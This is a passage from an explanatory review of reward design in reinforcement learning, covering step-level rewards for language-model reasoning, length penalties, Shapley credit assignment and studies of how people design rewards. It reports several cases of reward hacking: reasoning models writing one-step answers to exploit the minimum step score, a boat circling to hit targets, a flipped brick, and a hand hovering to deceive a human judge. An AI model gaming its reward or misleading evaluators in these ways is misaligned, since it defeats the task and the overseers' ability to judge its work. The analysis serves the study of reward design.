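If the step scores are summed, a padded wrong answer earns more than twice as much as a short correct one. Averaging them removes the benefit of padding a correct answer, but padding still raises the reward for a wrong one, which may be one reason for the long solutions in the GSM8K experiment. Taking the minimum rewards neither kind of padding.

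Subtracting 1 from every step score, which amounts to a step penalty, also removes the incentive to pad an answer. The short correct answer then totals −0.4 and the padded one −1. But an answer with no steps totals 0 and beats both, just as an agent can escape a penalty by ending its episode early. The designer therefore also has to reward a correct final answer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum with the minimum, using a scoring model that they had trained on human judgements of reasoning steps. They did this by giving each step score rᵢ a weight:

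rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As the setting T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and the other scores go to zero. The learning algorithm adds up the scores from each step onwards, so the worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero.

With the plain sum of step scores, training collapsed almost immediately. In one example, the answer started with three preparation steps, which scored well, followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Training made the preparation more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model learned to prepare without solving anything. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training matched the results of training on final answers in about 30% of the training steps. That figure doesn't include the work of collecting the human judgements or training the scoring model.

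The minimum also has a weakness, since an extra step can lower it but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues report that their models exploited the step scores partly by writing answers with only one step or none. Their best model, which also received a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

Another option is to reward progress. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes several methods that score a partial answer by its estimated probability of leading to success. If a step earns the change in that probability, a solution that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1 earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A useless restatement leaves the probability unchanged, so it earns nothing. Rewarding steps this way is potential-based shaping with γ = 1.

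A program can estimate the probability by having the model finish the same partial answer many times. This is possible with text, but not with a robot that can't return to an earlier position. It also takes a lot of computation. Eight completions from each of ten steps add up to 80 extra completions for one answer, and each estimate near 0.5 still has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the progress that many single steps make.

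A small amount of process reward can help when the final answer is a poor indicator of the quality of the reasoning. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the reward weight for matching a reference chain of reasoning. Training on final answers alone made the models worse at abductive problems, in which they must explain given facts, than they were before training. A weight of 0.2 on the reasoning was enough to reverse this decline. In the GSM8K experiment, a weight of 0.1 appeared to do harm, so no small weight seems safe in every setting.

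### Redistributing the final reward

When people's preferences define a good answer, developers often train a reward model that gives a single score to the finished text. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, split this score between parts of the text using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The share of a part u is

SV(u) = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with u) − v(S) ]

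Here N is the number of parts, v is the reward model's score for an incomplete text, and the sum runs over every set S of parts other than u. The formula averages how much u adds to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added to the text.

Suppose a film review has two parts, "slow at first" and "but deeply moving", which score −2 and 3 separately and 2 together, and an empty text scores 0. The first part adds −2 if it comes first and 2 − 3 = −1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, −1.5. The second part adds 3 if it comes first and 2 − (−2) = 4 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. The shares total 2, the score of the whole review.

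Without discounting, the best policy stays the same because every finished text keeps its original total reward. Padding brings no extra reward unless the reward model prefers longer texts. The method would have no effect in standard GRPO, which uses only the total reward. Cao and colleagues used PPO, however, where the timing of a reward can affect the advantages of individual tokens.

They compared the Shapley shares with giving the whole score at the end and with spreading it evenly over the tokens. The table shows the reward model's average scores after training, over five runs:

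| Task | At the end | Spread evenly | Shapley shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Training with Shapley shares was also faster. Spreading the same score evenly made little difference to summaries and lowered performance on instructions. These results are good evidence for the third rule, that a dense reward helps only if the designer chooses its values well.

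The models were small or old. The scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, so part of the gain may not reflect better writing. In 61.2% of comparisons, a separate language model preferred summaries from models trained with Shapley shares to summaries from models trained with a final score. For instructions, it preferred the Shapley-trained models' responses 56.3% of the time.

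An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of parts, or over a million scores for 20 parts, so Cao and colleagues used an approximation and grouped tokens into phrases or sentences. On summaries, phrase-level shares gave more improvement per hour of computing than the other methods, but token-level shares did worse than a method that needs less computing and divides the score using the reward model's attention weights. The approach also needs a reward model that can score incomplete text, which a program that only checks the final answer to a maths problem can't do.

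### Milestones for agents

For agents that use websites or apps, a subgoal is often a milestone such as opening the right page. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes milestones for web agents because these agents often get stuck in unproductive loops. Deciding which steps deserve credit is the difficult part. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a language model to produce milestones and matches the agent's actions to them. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent lists its own decisive turns, usually two to five, and receives no reward at all if the list is invalid.

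*MileGPO* (2026) looks for milestones in the states that successful attempts have in common. In tests on household tasks and online shopping, relying on these shared states alone could add misleading credit, since an agent can pass through a state on the way to success without having made progress there. Weighting milestones by their reliability and comparing different actions taken from the same state gave better results.

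Researchers don't seem to have tested whether milestone rewards for language models should rise towards the goal. The dense TravelPlanner reward does in effect rise. With eight commonsense rules, each of the first seven that a plan meets adds 0.125. The eighth adds 1.125 because it completes the category, or 2.125 if the plan already meets all the hard constraints. But neither study tried the small early rewards without the large final ones, so it is unknown whether the rise helps.

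There is less reason to expect rising subgoal rewards to help here than on the 60-state chain. With γ = 1, the rewards don't have to rise to make up for discounting, although an agent could still gain by collecting the same subgoal reward repeatedly.

### Penalties for length and tool calls

The closest equivalent to a step penalty is a charge for each token. If an answer has L tokens, the simplest version is

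r = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − cL

With c = 0.0001, another 2,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.2, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. On an easy question, where they might raise it from 95% to 96%, the penalty makes the response much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. On a hard question, where they might raise it from 10% to 25%, the model still gets a higher expected reward by stopping early, which lowers its accuracy.

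The penalty also trains the model to give shorter wrong answers to questions it can't solve. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, seven of them with 1,000 tokens and one with 200. Without the penalty, all the advantages are zero. With the penalty, the short answer gets +2.65 and the others −0.38, just as if the short answer had been the only correct one. Even a tiny penalty has this effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out c.

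Unlike a step penalty in Q-learning, a token penalty in GRPO steers the model towards shorter text, not towards untried actions, and the shorter text may be no nearer to a solution. It could still save training time, because shorter answers take less computing. A safer version charges only for correct answers:

r = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − cL)

A group of wrong answers then has no effect, and as long as cL is below 1, any correct answer still earns more than a wrong one.

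A penalty for tool calls can stop an agent from searching altogether. The successful examples that Wu and colleagues used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2 tool calls, so a penalty of 0.01 per call would reduce the return of a similar attempt by 0.092. The 1.5B model succeeded 6.9% of the time before reinforcement learning. If it made that many calls and received a reward of 1 for success, its average return would be 0.069 − 0.092 = −0.023, while answering without searching would give 0. A trained model with a 34% success rate would average about 0.25, but the model might never reach that rate. The off-path penalty in the MysteryPath maze stopped exploration in the same way. Wu and colleagues avoided this risk by limiting calls to 60 without penalising them.

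The learning algorithm can affect the length of answers even if the reward doesn't. Zhu and colleagues' version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.38, each token has a weight of −0.0038 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.00038 in one of 1,000. Training discourages each token of the longer answer less, which can make wrong answers longer. Wu and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens with the same advantage have the same weight.

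In their GSM8K experiment, Palandye and colleagues penalised solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The model trained on step scores alone still produced the solutions whose lengths differed most from the reference. The researchers did not train a version without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty shortened solutions or reduced accuracy, or whether it changed the speed of learning.

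## Failures in practice and studies of how people design rewards

Many of the failures described so far appeared in experiments designed to compare rewards. The best-known failures come from people who were trying to train an agent to do a task and found that it was collecting rewards without doing the task. Their reports rarely include a controlled comparison, but usually show which reward the agent was collecting.

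### A bicycle, a boat and a brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

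Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal. A lap with a radius of 30 metres brings it about 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back, so each lap earns 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the episode, so 17 laps earn more than arriving does. If the agent also lost 1 for every metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing. Potential-based shaping subtracts reward in this way, and *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that don't follow the potential formula.

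*Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) describes the loop as optimal under the bicycle's reward, but that depends on the discounting. In the example, circling earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, compared with 1 for riding straight, so it has the higher return only if a reward 1,000 metres ahead keeps at least 68% of its value. An agent that discounts more heavily would do better to ride to the goal, and if it circles, it may just not have learned to steer yet. Either way, the reward measured progress poorly because it counted movement towards the goal and ignored movement away from it.

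OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to exploit a repeatable subgoal in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

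OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score as the whole reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but OpenAI had not added these points to a reward for finishing. The shaping theorem would not have helped, because it shows how to preserve the original reward's best policy, which is useful only if that reward is already correct.

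One repair is to count each target once per race, so that the agent can score only three hits in the lagoon before it has to move on for more. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, human feedback or experience of similar games, but did not test any of these in the post. Human feedback can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the person judging it think it had succeeded.

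The third case is a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave it a reward of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. They report three failures that occurred while they were designing these rewards: the agent learned a grip that was useless for stacking, flipped the brick over, or held the brick without stacking it.

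According to Krakovna and colleagues, the flip happened because the reward used the height of the brick's bottom face as a proxy for lifting the brick. Turning the brick upside down raises that face without lifting the brick. They suggest also checking that the top face is above the bottom one and that the brick lines up with the one below.

The agent did not learn to stack because of the weights and timing of the rewards. The reward for lifting stopped before the one for stacking began. Suppose 100 steps remain and the rewards arrive on every step. Holding the brick earns 25 in total. Letting go earns 1 per step for perhaps 90 steps if the brick lands properly, and nothing if it falls. Trying to stack is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. A skilled agent would stack, but a beginner that succeeds one time in ten would average only 9 by trying, so it would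 learn to hold on.

### A bonus for tight packing

Nobody measured how much the faulty reward harmed performance in the three older cases, but Aydın (2026) measured the effect of an added reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing*. The task is to fit items of different weights into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Each item starts in its own bin, and at every step the agent merges two bins whose contents fit in one. The episode ends when no two bins can be merged. The number of bins left is the number of items minus the number of merges, so a reward of +1 per merge is correct. This is a step penalty with its sign reversed, because a longer episode is better here.

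Aydın compared this reward with one that added a bonus for merging heavy bins:

r = 1 + 2ℓᵢℓⱼ/C²

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the two loads and C is the capacity. The agents trained with PPO on random sets of 50 items and then packed 1,615 benchmark instances. The table gives the average percentage of bins used beyond the best known number, with a standard heuristic for comparison. The heuristic, first-fit decreasing, sorts the items from heaviest to lightest and puts each in the first bin with room.

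| Instances | Heuristic | +1 per merge | With bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falkenauer T (80) | 14.69 | 11.88 | 10.47 |
| Scholl 1 (720) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.58 |
| Scholl 2 (480) | 3.01 | 2.31 | 2.99 |
| Hard28 (28) | 1.20 | 1.21 | 5.49 |
| All nine families (1,615) | 2.66 | 2.31 | 3.81 |

The bonus helped on Falkenauer T, where the best packing fills every bin exactly with three items, and made the results worse on all eight other families. The agent found 342 optimal packings with the bonus and 729 without it. Aydın explains that the bonus favours packing bins tightly early on, which helps only if the items happen to suit it.

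Aydın calls the bonus potential-based, since it equals the increase in

Φ = Σ (load/C)²

summed over the bins. But the shaping theorem requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends, and here it isn't. With γ = 1, the bonuses in an episode add up to the final potential minus the starting one. The starting potential is the same for every packing of the same items, but the final one is not. Two bins filled to 100% and 50% have a final potential of 1.25, while two bins filled to 75% each have 1.125. Both packings use two bins, but the bonus favours the uneven one.

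Setting the final potential to zero would have cancelled the whole bonus at the last merge, and probably removed any benefit. Aydın's version of PPO scores an action by the undiscounted reward still to come, minus a baseline for the current state. Correct shaping lowers the reward still to come by Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, and an accurate baseline falls by the same amount, so the score stays the same. Apart from errors in the baseline, then, the bonus affected learning only through the final potential, which should have been zero.

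The bonus can also make a packing with an extra bin earn the most reward, but only if the packing with the fewest bins leaves at least two bins' worth of space unused. That was probably uncommon in training, since on similar instances the heuristic needed 26.2 bins on average for items that would fill about 24.7, leaving about 1.5 bins' worth unused. More likely, the bonus did harm because an agent that can't reliably find the best packing accepts a higher risk of an extra bin in return for fuller ones.

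Aydın trained each version only once, and elsewhere in the study, repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.4 bins. On the smallest Falkenauer T instances, which need 20 bins, a difference of 0.4 bins is 2 percentage points, more than the 1.4 points by which the bonus helped on this family. The evidence of harm is more convincing, because on Hard28 the bonus added about three bins per instance.

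Aydın also tried giving the whole reward at the end, as minus the number of bins. On 20 small Falkenauer T instances, this did worse than a reward of +1 per merge on three instances and better on none.

### Trial and error

Popov and colleagues found their mistakes by watching the trained agent, and many designers seem to work the same way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bradley Knox and colleagues examined ten published papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, and asked the papers' authors how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight groups that described the process had written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the terms or their weights until the agent drove well enough.

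The weights in such a sum can have consequences the designer did not intend. If a car gets 1 for every kilometre of progress and −100 for a collision, and γ = 1, an optimal agent will accept one more collision whenever doing so gains more than 100 kilometres. The designer may not notice this if the trained car happens to drive well in the tests.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to ask for the details missing from the other nine. Without these details, a reader can't tell what the reward encourages. With γ = 0.99, for example, a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value. Those 100 steps take 10 seconds if the agent acts ten times a second, but 100 seconds if it acts once a second. The survey was small, and it documents how people designed rewards rather than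 how often those rewards were faulty. Knox and colleagues suspected that incompletely described rewards are more likely to be faulty, but did not test this.

They also knew of no research on what trial-and-error design leads to. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using computational experiments and observing experts as they designed rewards. They found two kinds of mistake. One is overfitting, where a designer tunes the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so it works less well with others. The other is an invalid specification, where the behaviour with the highest return is not the intended one.

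Booth and colleagues trace the second mistake to experts' habit of judging each state and action separately, although the agent maximises the total reward. For example, giving the state beside the goal a lower reward than the goal looks right, but the agent may earn more by waiting there than by reaching the goal, as it could with raw progress scores. The experts were doing a set exercise, so they might make mistakes at a different rate in a long project with more testing.

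The two kinds of mistake can hide each other. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a good algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. If a designer stops adjusting the reward once a weak agent behaves well, the reward may still be invalid, and a better algorithm will then appear to make things worse.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, without relying on one trained agent. In the bicycle task, a designer could compare the circling path with a direct one and see that the reward ranks circling higher. The measure is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences, and it would reveal this fault only if someone thought to include a circling path.

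### Language models that write rewards

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. They write several reward functions as code, train an agent with each, and revise the best one using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares such methods. In one example, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but after a million training steps the best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

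Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly changed the weights, much as the designers of driving rewards had done by hand. Further rounds brought less and less improvement. The researchers also tested 30 refinements of the process, including some of their own, and only four clearly helped.

They then checked whether high scores on the benchmarks' human-written reference rewards meant good behaviour. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid robot walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

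The raters were not independent, and nearly all their ratings for this benchmark were the lowest possible, so the ratings hardly distinguished the high-scoring policies from the rest. Better evidence comes from two simple programs that the researchers wrote by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. The fault was therefore in the reference rewards and did not depend on an odd training result.

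In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences. The weighted sum seems to have given force too little weight, or none.

### Missing successes and the need for a signal

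Cases like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and other researchers. Nobody counted the projects in which an added reward worked as intended, so the 60 could be a large or tiny share of all attempts. Failures like the boat that goes in circles on fire are also more interesting to report than successes.

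Designers who check their rewards by watching the agent will catch some kinds of failure much more often than others, so reports can miss failures as well as successes. A boat going the wrong way is easy to see, for example, but excessive force on an arm is hard to see on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's judgements of whether a robot had completed its task agreed well with the benchmark score for simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the humanoid (0.26).

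Unprotected dense rewards can also work. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping, without the formula that guarantees the best policy stays the same. These successes don't show that a designer's first reward is likely to be right, because the published reward may be the last of many attempts.

Designers who use dense rewards have a good reply to the failure stories, which is that the agent would never have found a sparse reward by chance. Popov and colleagues' results support them. They trained ten agents with each version of the stacking reward, always starting with both bricks on the table:

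| Reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | nothing |
| Lifting and stacking | to lift the brick, slowly |
| Reaching, lifting and stacking | to lift the brick much sooner, but not to stack it |
| The same, plus smooth rewards for getting closer | the whole task |

Random movements can complete a simple reaching task fairly often, but they almost never grasp a brick and place it precisely on another within the 7.5 seconds the arm had.

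The smooth rewards supplied the missing signal between lifting and stacking by giving between 0.25 and 0.5 per step, rising as the held brick approached the other one. This also meant that the agent gave up more reward by letting go. With 100 steps left, an agent holding the brick in the best position could earn 50, so trying to stack was worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 56% of the time. The agents learned to stack anyway, presumably because a brick that is already in position is easy to place.

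Popov and colleagues also found a way to train agents without dense rewards. They started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some began just before the brick was in place. All ten agents then learned from the stacking reward alone within a million steps, which is less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. Learning the task from scratch with the dense reward took up to ten million steps. The stacking reward alone did not work with a simpler version, which started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.

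This makes the designers' reply less general, because a sparse reward can be enough if the agent starts close to success. But someone first has to provide a demonstration or a working controller. The agents had learned nothing from the stacking reward when they started from the normal positions, so the controller was probably trained with a dense reward.
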